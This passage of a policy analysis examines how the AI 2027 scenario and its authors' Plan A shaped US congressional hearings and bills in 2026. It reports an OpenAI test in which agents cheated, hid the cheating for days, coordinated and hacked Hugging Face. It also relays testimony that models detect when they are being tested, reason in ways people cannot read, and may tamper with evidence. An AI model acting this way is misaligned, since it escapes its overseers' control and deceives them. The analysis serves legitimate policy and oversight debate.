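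Kokotajlo's appearance before Hawley and Kim came about three weeks after the insiders' warnings. Congress was therefore already alarmed when it heard from him.

### What is known about staff

Congressional staff may know AI 2027 better than members do, since staff write questions and prepare material for hearings. At the June 2025 hearing, Krishnamoorthi said his staff had written the question about eating disorders that he used to compare Claude with the Chinese model DeepSeek. A staffer who had read AI 2027 could also have drafted Moran's question about automated research, and nothing in the transcript would show it.

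No named staffer is known to have said they read the scenario. The best evidence comes from the AI Futures Project, which lists congressional staffers among the players of its tabletop exercise. Players probably remember more of the scenario than people who skimmed the web page. But the group does not name the staffers or their offices, and it has an interest in showing that its work reaches Washington. It is also unclear whether any of the staffers told their bosses about the exercise or were persuaded by it.

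Another second-hand report has less to do with the scenario. A volunteer for PauseAI, a campaign group, wrote in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog that his representative's office had credited him with making it more aware of AI risk. He had done this just by calling and emailing repeatedly. He did not claim that anyone in the office had read AI 2027, and the office may have credited him to be polite to a constituent who called often.

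## How have the authors put their case to Washington?

Kokotajlo and his AI 2027 co-authors have put their case to Washington in private exercises and conversations, in a policy plan they published in July 2026, and in Kokotajlo's testimony to a Senate subcommittee that September. In 2025 they were forecasting what the government would do, but by the hearing Kokotajlo was asking it to make AI companies disclose more and to cut the computing power those companies use for AI research.

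### Exercises and private conversations

In a tabletop exercise, each player represents a government, a company or another party to a crisis. An organizer describes the situation, the players decide what their side does, and the organizer works out what happens next. The AI Futures Project's version starts in the scenario's April 2027. A congressional staffer playing the president might have to decide how hard to race while the evidence about the AI is still ambiguous.

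A four-hour exercise can teach an official things that are easy to miss when reading the scenario, such as how little time there would be to consult anyone. But it is poor evidence of what the players believe. They have to accept the premise in order to play, so a staffer who considers it absurd can still play the president well.

The authors have also had less formal contacts. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* mentions discussions with policymakers, national security experts and AI policy leaders. It is not known which policymakers these were or what they told the authors. These details matter because one conversation with a senior official could have more effect than a public hearing.

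Advocates also took the scenario to Washington. On the day it came out, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* (2025) summarized the story and said policymakers should absorb it. It then repeated recommendations the group had already made for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, chiefly that the government should begin national security audits of the most advanced AI systems. The group also wanted officials to collect data on cyber incidents from AI companies and speed up research into explaining what AI systems do.

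AI 2027 added a new argument for the existing audit proposal. The Center for AI Policy said the United States had to address the risks whether superintelligence was one year away or ten. Its support was not fully independent, since Thomas Larsen had founded the group before he helped write the scenario.

### Why they moved from forecasting to advice

Neither ending of AI 2027 was a plan, so an official who believed the scenario would still not have known what to do. In October 2025, the AI Futures Project announced in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that its next big project would show roughly how the US government should act as AI took off, and that a "policy playbook" would set out the arguments for its recommendations.

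The group wanted to write another story as well as a list of policies, because it thinks many proposals fail what it calls scenario scrutiny. The test is to write down a plausible series of events in which the proposal makes the world better. If the writer keeps running into difficulties, the proposal has weak points that are easy to miss in an abstract argument. One such proposal might be to stop AI development when serious warning signs appear. In AI 2027, the warning signs are circumstantial, the rival is two months behind, and a committee with the power to stop development chooses, 6–4, to continue. Supporters of the proposal would have to explain what would have changed those votes.

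The AI Futures Project suspects that few people do this because working through their own policy might expose embarrassing problems, and working through a rival's takes a lot of effort for little gain in the argument. The group compares its approach to US military war games about Taiwan.

Its members also gave a moral reason. They guess that the heads of the leading AI companies understand the dangers of the race but continue because each considers himself a lesser evil than his rivals or Xi Jinping. The authors agree that choosing the lesser evil is generally right. But they did not want to advocate a strategy with such a high chance of extinction or dictatorship, so they decided to describe something they thought was actually good.

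Scenario scrutiny is limited because the people who write a scenario also choose its events. They can have the other government act reasonably just when their plan needs it to. One remedy is for people with different plans to write their own scenarios. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, called for this the day after the group published its plan. He linked to several rival proposals, including the White House's AI Action Plan, and said that nobody had publicly gamed out any of them in nearly as much depth.

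### AI 2040: Plan A

The plan came out on 9 July 2026. Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and Dean wrote it with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents the plan as what its authors think should happen. They do not expect governments to adopt it, but they consider it plausible enough to aim for, and they predict what would follow if governments adopted it.

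In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence. The agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 through a verified slowdown, which the two governments in AI 2027 discuss but never achieve.

The deal would make AI research public. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about everything except model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to run it. Outsiders could then check a company's work, and dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the leaders. The plan also includes what the authors call "mutually assured compute destruction". The name comes from nuclear deterrence and presumably means that each side could destroy the other's AI computing power if the deal broke down.

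In a summary for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Rodriguez and Cox explain that each country would regulate its own companies and let the others verify what was happening. There would be no single world regulator. The agreement would begin with the United States and China and eventually include every country with a major AI program or an important part of the chip supply chain.

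On this account, checking is possible because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large datacenters that governments could declare. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new datacenter. A secret project could still run on smuggled chips, but it would fall behind the open ones.

Plan A therefore responds to the doubt Vance raised with Douthat, that China might not pause if America did. It assumes only that America could detect cheating in time, not that Beijing is trustworthy. If the cost estimates are right, money is a smaller obstacle than the mutual distrust that makes the talks fail in AI 2027.

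Open research may be even harder to sell in Washington. In AI 2027, theft helps China keep up, and American officials respond with more secrecy. Plan A would give Chinese competitors most of what a spy would want to steal. The authors accept this because they think secrecy makes the race worse. When companies work in secret, nobody outside can tell whether they are cutting corners, and the winner could gain sole control of superintelligence.

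Plan A offers no support to any official who took comfort from the slowdown ending of AI 2027. The AI Futures Project now summarizes the scenario as a prediction of "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". The slowdown ending depends on the winner of the race having a substantial lead and slowing down alone to make its AI safe, and the group does not expect either.

*Total research transparency would be nice*, a post by an outsider on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the basic proposal an arms control deal at heart and "an old and simple idea". The new part is the attempt to work out how to implement it.

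Tóth Csaba, a reader commenting on the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues, argued that the authors had neglected politics. He thought most politicians treat AI and China as separate problems, and that the authors wrongly assumed American leaders would see them as one by 2028. The record does not support him on this, because Vance and the members of the House China committee constantly connected the two, though usually as a reason to go faster on AI.

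His stronger objection is that he could not find a scenario in which the US government simply takes over the AI companies. If candidates are competing to look tough on an unpopular industry, a takeover is easier to explain to voters than a treaty about chips. AI 2027 includes a partial takeover, in which the President forces OpenBrain's rivals to close their AGI projects.

### How they rated their chances

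The authors did not expect the Trump administration to adopt the plan. Axios reported that they knew they faced a gridlocked Congress, an administration that had only recently come around to AI safety, and tensions with China. Kokotajlo said it was still good to recommend the right thing "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". He may have formed that view by talking to policymakers, but he could also have reached it from the news in July 2026.

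According to the announcement of his interview on *Scaling Laws*, Lawfare's podcast about AI law, he had already changed his mind about how likely policymakers were to adopt Plan A. The announcement gives neither a figure nor the direction of the change.

Scott Alexander, who is not one of Plan A's six authors, appealed to patriotism in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He asked what it would take for Americans to remember the arrival of AI as one of the country's finest hours, alongside the Revolution and D-Day. The plan came out the week after the country's 250th birthday, which he called a total coincidence. AI 2027, by contrast, warned American leaders of a catastrophe and gave them very little to be proud of.

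### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI said that an AI agent had escaped containment during a security test and set off a hack of Hugging Face, according to a news report that the Office of Rep. Lieu reposted. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own. Chris Painter, the president of METR, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents for the test. About 1,200 joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

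Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it. He described the attack on Hugging Face as an offshoot of this more ambitious effort.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate at its offices for six days. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) names them as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. Greenblatt had published Plan A with Kokotajlo and the others weeks earlier, so one of its authors had firsthand access to the evidence. Platformer pointed out that the law did not require OpenAI to publish as much detail as the researchers' 91-page report contained.

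Senators soon asked whether the investigators had seen enough. In a letter to OpenAI dated 9 September, the Office of Sen. Blumenthal (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that the company had dictated the terms of the inquiry and allowed access to only one week of data. The next day, Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was investigating the breach. Hawley wrote that the American people deserved to know the details.

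OpenAI's agents broke rules and hid what they were doing, much like Agent-4 in AI 2027. But they were trying to do well on a test, not to control their successors. The incident is good evidence that AI agents can work together against their instructions and conceal it, though much weaker evidence that they would form a long-term plan to take power.

### Kokotajlo's argument to the senators

Hawley chairs the Senate's Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, is its ranking member. Their hearing on 30 September 2026 was titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs, *Rogue AI*, 2026). In keeping with the title, the discussion was mainly about cyberattacks and who should pay for them.

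Hawley had also invited Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

Kokotajlo used his five minutes to connect the incident with automated AI research. He began by saying that Anthropic and OpenAI are racing towards superintelligence and plan to get there by having AI do the research. He gave that step a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2028.

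He then said that the people in charge, who now resemble managers with AI employees, would after automation be more like the board of a company whose entire staff is AI, and would depend on the AIs to explain what was going on. There could be hundreds of times as many agents as in the Hugging Face attack. He quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who had written that he barely looks at raw code anymore and struggles to engage deeply with the models' explanations.

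This would be less worrying if the AIs were reliable, so Kokotajlo turned next to alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He said the field was more like psychology than engineering, and that a company could easily believe it had solved a problem when it had only applied "duct tape". The agents in the July incident had apparently had some alignment training, and had reasonable-looking scores on tests of it.

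He also expected companies to get worse at noticing the problem, for three reasons. AI systems increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, so good behavior in a test is weak evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Their written reasoning, which researchers have been able to read for the past few years, is becoming a less useful guide to what they are thinking. And as AI systems get better at hacking, they could tamper with the evidence.

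He concluded that companies would put AIs they could not check in charge of building the next ones, and that those systems would later run much of the economy and become part of the military. He called this "a recipe for disaster".

The strength of this argument is that most of it does not depend on a date. If automation came in 2032 instead of 2028, people would still be relying on explanations from systems they could not check. His claim that the detection problem will keep getting worse is weaker. Researchers could improve their tools, and the trend and recent failure he described to the senators do not prove otherwise.

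This argument is familiar from AI 2027's story of OpenBrain and Agent-4, but Kokotajlo did not name AI 2027 or Plan A in his spoken statement. He introduced himself as a former OpenAI forecaster who now leads a small research nonprofit. It is unconfirmed whether his full written testimony names the scenario. Press accounts of the questioning do not mention a senator bringing it up, but they quote only a small part of the roughly two-hour hearing.

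He had good reason to build his case on the July incident instead, because it had already happened and nobody at the hearing disputed it.

### What he asked for

Kokotajlo first asked for much more transparency. He said there had been several rogue swarms, including at least one that seriously compromised OpenAI's own systems, but that METR could investigate only one incident. He compared this to investigating a worker's death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaur escapes.

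LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Kokotajlo wanted the law to require AI companies to disclose their incident logs to third parties. The companies would also have to reveal how they divide their computing power between safety research and other work, and provide information that helps outsiders measure and predict how fast AI is improving.

His other request was for companies to move computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested reducing that to, for example, 10%. The companies could use the rest for safety research or to serve customers at lower prices.

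This would slow research, but probably not to a fifth of its present speed, because researchers with less computing power would drop their least promising experiments first. The limit would also allow more research as companies' computing power grew. If a company's total doubled every year, it would grow fivefold in about 2.3 years, and 10% of it would then match the amount the company uses for research today. Research would still be slower than without the limit, but a fixed percentage would only delay it.

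Companies would also have a reason to relabel their research. An experiment that makes a model more useful to customers could count as product development, and some safety work also makes models more capable. A regulator could not enforce the 10% figure without knowing how companies were using their computers, so this request depends on the transparency request.

The two requests are much more modest than Plan A. They cover only American companies and require neither a treaty nor Chinese inspectors. Congress could pass the disclosure rules without deciding whether superintelligence is near. But Kokotajlo's spoken statement did not mention China, so it left out both the strongest objection to slowing down and the part of Plan A meant to answer it.

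LaCasse reports one partial answer, which is that making American companies devote less to improving their AI could also slow China's progress. This is plausible if Chinese developers build on American advances, but it is hard to argue to a senator who believes China is close behind and can catch up alone.

### The other witnesses

Painter's testimony focused more on incidents than on forecasts. In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) said that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems do. But he supported part of what Kokotajlo wanted. According to the Broadband Breakfast reporter Akshaya Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, Painter called for companies to publish more information about incidents and about the abilities of their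 most advanced models. A senator could therefore support more disclosure based on Painter's evidence without accepting any prediction about superintelligence.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, came closest to Kokotajlo's forecast. He said the leading companies could build fully automated AI researchers within two years, Liu reported. He described the recent incidents as "warning shots". His main proposal was "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as employees and test a model throughout its development. This would give them more access than the six days OpenAI allowed after the July attack.

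Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, focused more on what happens after an AI agent does damage. He told the senators that courts could already apply state negligence and product liability law, and that the Federal Trade Commission could use its ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Criminal law is a worse fit because hacking charges can require proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote for people. Roll Call reported that he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, which would make them pay for harm even if nobody could prove they had been careless. He wanted this for serious cases such as deaths, injuries and damage to critical infrastructure. He also suggested letting victims of AI cyberattacks sue under the main federal hacking law.

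Liability could make companies more careful, since they would expect to pay for attacks like the one in July. It helps less with the danger Kokotajlo described, because a court can act only after somebody has noticed the harm, and no damages would be enough if people had permanently lost control. Darren Chua, a reader who watched the hearing and commented on Kokotajlo's post about it, understood him to accept liability as necessary but not sufficient. Chua added that companies have a strong financial reason to be first, and that penalties come long after the harm.

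The fifth witness, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos, talked about people who use AI to attack water and power systems. He said AI was making such attacks faster and easier rather than enabling new kinds, and that many small utilities lacked the staff and money to watch their networks. His testimony suited the hearing's title but had little to do with misalignment, because the AI in these attacks does what its user wants.

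### How the senators responded

Hawley was interested mainly in liability. He said that an AI agent is a product, and that people who make one recklessly should be responsible if it shuts down a bank or a hospital emergency room. He had announced a bill to that effect the day before. According to LaCasse, Hawley was unsure that AI would cause human extinction but deeply concerned about the rise in cyberattacks.

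He therefore called for regulation without accepting Kokotajlo's main warning. He also objected that the companies wanted an exemption from antitrust law and wanted to write the rules themselves, and he answered "No" to both. Without an exemption, companies would find it harder to agree to slow down, because antitrust law might treat such an agreement as collusion. This is less of a problem for Kokotajlo, who wanted the government to impose the limits.

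Kim was closer to Kokotajlo on transparency. At the White House the day before the hearing, several heads of AI companies had signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". Kim said Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments and had to make sure they were not "empty declarations", Roll Call reported. He also worried that policymakers did not know how many incidents had occurred, because companies might never report many of them.

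Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, also asked about transparency and incident reporting, although her concerns were fraud and harm to children. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, spoke for a bill he had written with Hawley for federal testing of advanced AI. The bill lists loss of control among the dangers. Disclosure and testing therefore had some support in both parties, though senators wanted them for different reasons.

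Most of the reported discussion about slowing AI development was about China. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but argued, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters of Michigan, the senior Democrat on the full committee, thought policymakers were caught "between a rock and a hard place" because limits on American companies alone could put the country at a disadvantage.

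Ernst made the same point that Vance had made to Douthat sixteen months earlier. It has less force against Kokotajlo's two requests at the hearing, since neither was for a pause. But a company that uses 10% of its computing power for research would progress more slowly than one that uses half, so Peters's version of the objection still applies.

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked why China, which severely restricts the internet and social media, would suddenly let rogue AI agents "go crazy" in its controlled economy and society. This is a reasonable challenge to the idea that China would accept any risk to win. It makes a deal with Beijing more plausible, but it doesn't show that China would slow down on its own, because a government can tightly control AI products at home and still race to build more powerful models.

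Gallego then asked Hobbhahn how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways that people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. Liu reported that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in non-English language that they could not fully understand. Hobbhahn said they could try training other models to translate, but called this a very brittle solution. The exchange supported Kokotajlo's warning that written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what AI systems are thinking.

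The proposal to limit computing power for AI research would have done the most to slow the race, but no senator is reported to have endorsed it.

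## Did bills or federal policy take up what the authors asked for?

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the measures the authors asked for. Some bills would give outsiders more information about AI companies, and one would let the government shut down a dangerous AI system. The White House had signed a voluntary safety accord with the leading companies and begun to discuss AI risks with China. But no sponsor or official is publicly recorded as giving AI 2027 as a reason, and most gave other reasons.

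The authors made most of their requests in July 2026 or later. AI 2027 recommended no policies. Plan A, which proposes a verified slowdown with China and relies on each government to restrain its own companies, came out in July 2026. Kokotajlo did not ask senators for disclosure rules and a limit on automated AI research until 30 September 2026. Federal action before July 2026 might reflect the scenario's warning, but it can't have followed Plan A. Transparency is a partial exception, because Kokotajlo and Dean Ball had already argued for it in *Time* in October 2024.

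### The Action Plan and the state laws

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, two months after Vance said he had read AI 2027. The plan, whose full title begins "Winning the AI Race", is mainly about innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. In the part closest to the authors' concerns, it assigns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, to evaluate the most advanced models.

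That idea predates AI 2027. A bipartisan House task force recommended better AI evaluations in December 2024, as Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, recalled at the January 2026 hearing transcribed in Lima-Strong's *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan* (2026). The Center for AI Policy had also asked for government audits before the scenario came out.

Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, complained at the same hearing that the plan "only minimally addresses the risks of AI". Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was particularly excited about the Genesis Mission, a federal program that uses government data and supercomputers to help scientists automate experiment design. The program is for fields such as medicine and energy, so it isn't the automated AI research that worries Kokotajlo, but an administration alarmed by AI 2027 would probably have addressed the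 difference.

The administration also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that, according to Lofgren, directs the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatens to withhold billions of dollars in broadband funding. Kratsios defended the order, arguing that a patchwork of state laws favors the biggest companies, which have the money to deal with it. The order worked against the authors' request for transparency, because as long as Congress passes no disclosure law, one is most likely to come from a state.

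### The turn towards safety in 2026

The administration's tone changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos. In July, a White House official said that Kratsios had been briefed on the OpenAI incident and was monitoring it, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). By September, Hawley thought the administration was already doing some informal testing of advanced AI.

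Trump himself did not make the same turn. On 14 September, the day he called the danger a hoax, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Fifteen days later he signed a safety accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, as well as Elon Musk and OpenAI's president.

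The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor to check whether they work, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) noted that the accord leaves open the possibility that these steps will later become law. Trump also planned a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

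Outside audits are a small step towards the transparency Kokotajlo wanted. The auditors report to the company's directors, whereas he wanted outsiders to see incident logs and learn how companies divide their computing power. The accord contains no reported limit on automated AI research. It can't have been a response to his testimony, which he gave the next day.

### AI on the agenda with China

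In May 2026, the American and Chinese governments planned to discuss AI risks when Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing. A week before the summit, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that both were considering putting AI on the agenda, according to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. In January, Trump's science adviser had told Congress that the administration was pushing back against global AI governance. Discussing AI risks with China was a real change for the administration, but it was consistent with that position because a conversation between two presidents gives the United Nations no authority over American companies.

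Bernie Sanders wanted much more from the summit. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he asked the two leaders to let top scientists share technical information and agree on red lines, and to make progress toward a treaty banning superintelligence. He compared this to the nuclear arms control that Reagan and Gorbachev negotiated.

Talking about AI risks is a necessary but very early step towards a verified slowdown. Plan A would have governments declare their datacenters and check each other's companies, and the record of the talks contains no such commitment. Xue Lan, one of the Chinese experts on Sanders's April panel, had suggested the less ambitious approach of looking for "safe zones" where the two countries' interests coincide, such as common safety standards. Agreeing on those standards would not necessarily stop the two countries from racing each other.

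Bessent's talk with China's vice premier in September showed that the subject was still open. But in the same month Trump wrote that Xi had just announced that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI", and promised that nobody would stop AI during his own presidency either. Under Plan A, an American president would treat such an announcement as a problem to negotiate over, whereas Trump used it to argue that America should keep going.

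AI 2027 may have prepared some officials to think about such talks, since its characters consider an arms control treaty. But the summit came a year after Vance's interview and only a month after Mythos, a model that can break into other people's computers. Such a model gives two rival governments an obvious reason to talk, with or without AI 2027.

### The bills in Congress

The table sets out the main bills and the authors' request that each comes closest to meeting.

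| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do | Latest known status | Closest request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Act | Krishnamoorthi | Require AGI to be aligned with human values and obey laws that apply to people | In preparation in June 2025; introduction unconfirmed | None |
| S. 2938 | Hawley and Blumenthal | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI | Sponsors pressed for a vote in September 2026 | Transparency |
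| Liability bill | Hawley | Hold developers responsible for harm done by their AI agents | Announced 29 September 2026 | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Lieu and Moran | Let Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown | In committee, late November 2026 | Power to intervene |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte and Trahan | Require public risk frameworks and outside audits | Introduced July 2026; changes under discussion | Transparency |
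| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development | Unveiled 23 September 2026 | Slowdown |
| Unreleased Senate draft | Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune | Require reasonable precautions against harm | Stalled in late September 2026 | Power to intervene |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the transparency Kokotajlo asked for. It would require large developers to publish how they handle AI risks, including whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the bill also proposes audits and transparency reports. The coverage doesn't mention any requirement for companies to disclose how they divide their computing power, which a regulator would need to know to enforce Kokotajlo's 10% limit. Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the bill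 with Obernolte, has said it should "just be the start".

Much of the argument about the FRONTIER Act is about state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers. This put off some Democrats and AI safety advocates. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a version that would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones. The text of that version was still unpublished a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

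The Senate draft has had the most powerful backers, since Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee and Thune is the majority leader. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a proposed "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask AI developers to prove they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

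This goes further than one might expect from Senate Republicans, but Cruz described the aim narrowly, as preventing catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". A person using AI to make such a weapon is a different danger from an AI that escapes control. The talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

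The Sanders–Casar bill is the only one in the table that would clearly stop automated AI research, because it would pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the agency would monitor the most advanced systems at every stage, including development. A company that broke the rules could face a "corporate death penalty", and a person could face 20 years in prison. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

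Sanders' bill defines superintelligence much more broadly than AI 2027 does, including any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* noted that on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president said might be powerful enough to count as AGI. On a strict reading, the bill could ban a model that people already use.

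The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is much more modest. Hawley said he wanted to put "a little more process" around the government's informal testing so that the testing would continue. The bill could give the government some of the evidence the authors want it to have, without also giving that evidence to the public.

Krishnamoorthi's AGI Safety Act addresses misalignment most directly, but it has made the least visible progress. Roll Call and Axios didn't mention it in their September 2026 surveys of AI bills.

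The midterms have improved the prospects of AI legislation, but not of these bills. Any that haven't passed by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced in the next Congress. Democrats won both chambers and are preparing bills on independent testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), but Trump can veto them. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the new Congress has an opening for light regulation. A pause is much less likely to pass.

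### Testing the Kill Switch Act

Three kinds of evidence could connect a measure to AI 2027: its sponsors proposed it soon after a documented encounter with the scenario, its text contains an idea distinctive to the authors, or the people involved name the scenario as a reason. The Kill Switch Act is a good test because it concerns loss of control, it has sponsors in both parties, and one of them, Nathaniel Moran, had asked about automated AI research at the June 2025 hearing on China.

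Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two weeks after Plan A came out and two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. There is no record of either encountering AI 2027 or Plan A, and Moran asked his question about automated research thirteen months before the bill. Lieu wrote on X that the bill dealt with an advanced AI model "that has gone rogue and escaped its guardrails", which fairly describes what OpenAI had just disclosed.

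Two days is very little time to write a bill with revenue thresholds and a scale of fines, so the sponsors had probably started before the incident. The incident better explains why they introduced the bill that week than where they got the idea. AI 2027 could have contributed to the idea, but so could Mythos or the many films about machines that nobody can switch off.

The bill would require companies to keep the ability to throttle, suspend, or shut down AI systems, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day.

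The idea of an off switch is not unique to AI 2027, and the bill's details suggest that its sponsors did not have the scenario in mind. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers systems that cost over $100 million to train, and only if an operator offering the system to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, the bill would not cover a new model at first, because the model would have no revenue from the year before. It would also not cover a model that a company kept for internal use, although Agent-4 does its damage inside OpenBrain in the scenario.

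The reporting deadlines are also too long for the scenario. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. AI 2027 estimates that by September 2027, AI is making OpenBrain's algorithmic progress about 50 times faster than it would be otherwise, so 15 days would bring roughly two years' worth of progress.

The bill might not even have covered the Hugging Face attack, because it excludes incidents during "structured testing" and the attack began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. Sponsors can respond to an incident with a bill that doesn't cover it, so this bill's poor fit with AI 2027 doesn't prove that its sponsors hadn't read the scenario, but nothing in its text suggests that they had.

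The power to order a shutdown is relevant to one problem in AI 2027, because the bill would give that decision to a cabinet secretary rather than a committee that includes company leaders. But the committee in the story could have stopped Agent-4 and chose not to. A president who thinks he is the only guardrail AI needs might not want his secretary to order a shutdown either.

Lieu told Bloomberg Government in November that the Kill Switch Act was "a common sense idea". Neither he nor Moran names AI 2027, Plan A or Kokotajlo in the reported statements. The bill therefore fails all three tests, although the first leaves some doubt about where the idea came from.

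### The other measures

Hawley has the best-documented contact with Kokotajlo of any member of Congress, but it came too late to explain his bills. He and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on S. 2938 two weeks before the hearing, and he announced his liability bill the day before it. His staff may have read Kokotajlo's written testimony early, since witnesses often submit it in advance, but Paul Ohm, not Kokotajlo, proposed liability at the hearing.

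In a letter quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), the senators also gave their reason, writing that "rogue AI agent swarms" hacking into public systems had removed lingering doubts about what such agents could do.

Sanders's bill shares more of the authors' goals than any other bill, but not the most important one. Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040 and then have people build it, while Sanders would ban it permanently. His demand also predates Plan A, since he was calling for a treaty to ban superintelligence in May 2026. He more likely got the idea from the April panel, where Zeng Yi mentioned a statement on stopping superintelligence that he, Xue and Max Tegmark had all supported. Sanders called for the treaty less than two weeks later, citing the scientists' warnings.

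The Action Plan appeared within months of Vance's interview, so on timing it is a likelier case of the scenario's influence than any of these bills. But nobody has shown that Vance worked on the relevant parts, and the plan emphasizes winning the race, which is the opposite of what an official convinced by the scenario's "race" ending would choose. If the scenario influenced the plan at all, it must have been through readers who took it as a warning about China.

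In September 2026, Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", The Straits Times reported. In a federal document written since then, "super intelligence" may refer only to a chatbot, so the term alone doesn't show that AI 2027 influenced the document.

These tests detect direct influence much better than slow influence. A staffer who played the tabletop exercise in 2025 might have found loss of control easier to take seriously in 2026, without citing the exercise or even thinking of it. Such influence may well exist, but Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, Anthropic's research and several other sources may well have had it too, and these measures give no way to separate their effects.

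### What moved Washington instead

The summer's security incidents are the best-supported explanation for the bills, because the sponsors cited them. Lieu, Hawley, Blumenthal and Sanders all mentioned the incidents within about two months of OpenAI's disclosure. The incidents also explain why sponsors with such different politics acted at the same time.

The incidents mostly improved the chances of proposals that already existed. Before OpenAI disclosed its incident, Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had proposed testing by the National Security Agency, and he then used the incident to support his case. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that Obernolte and Trahan had published in June.

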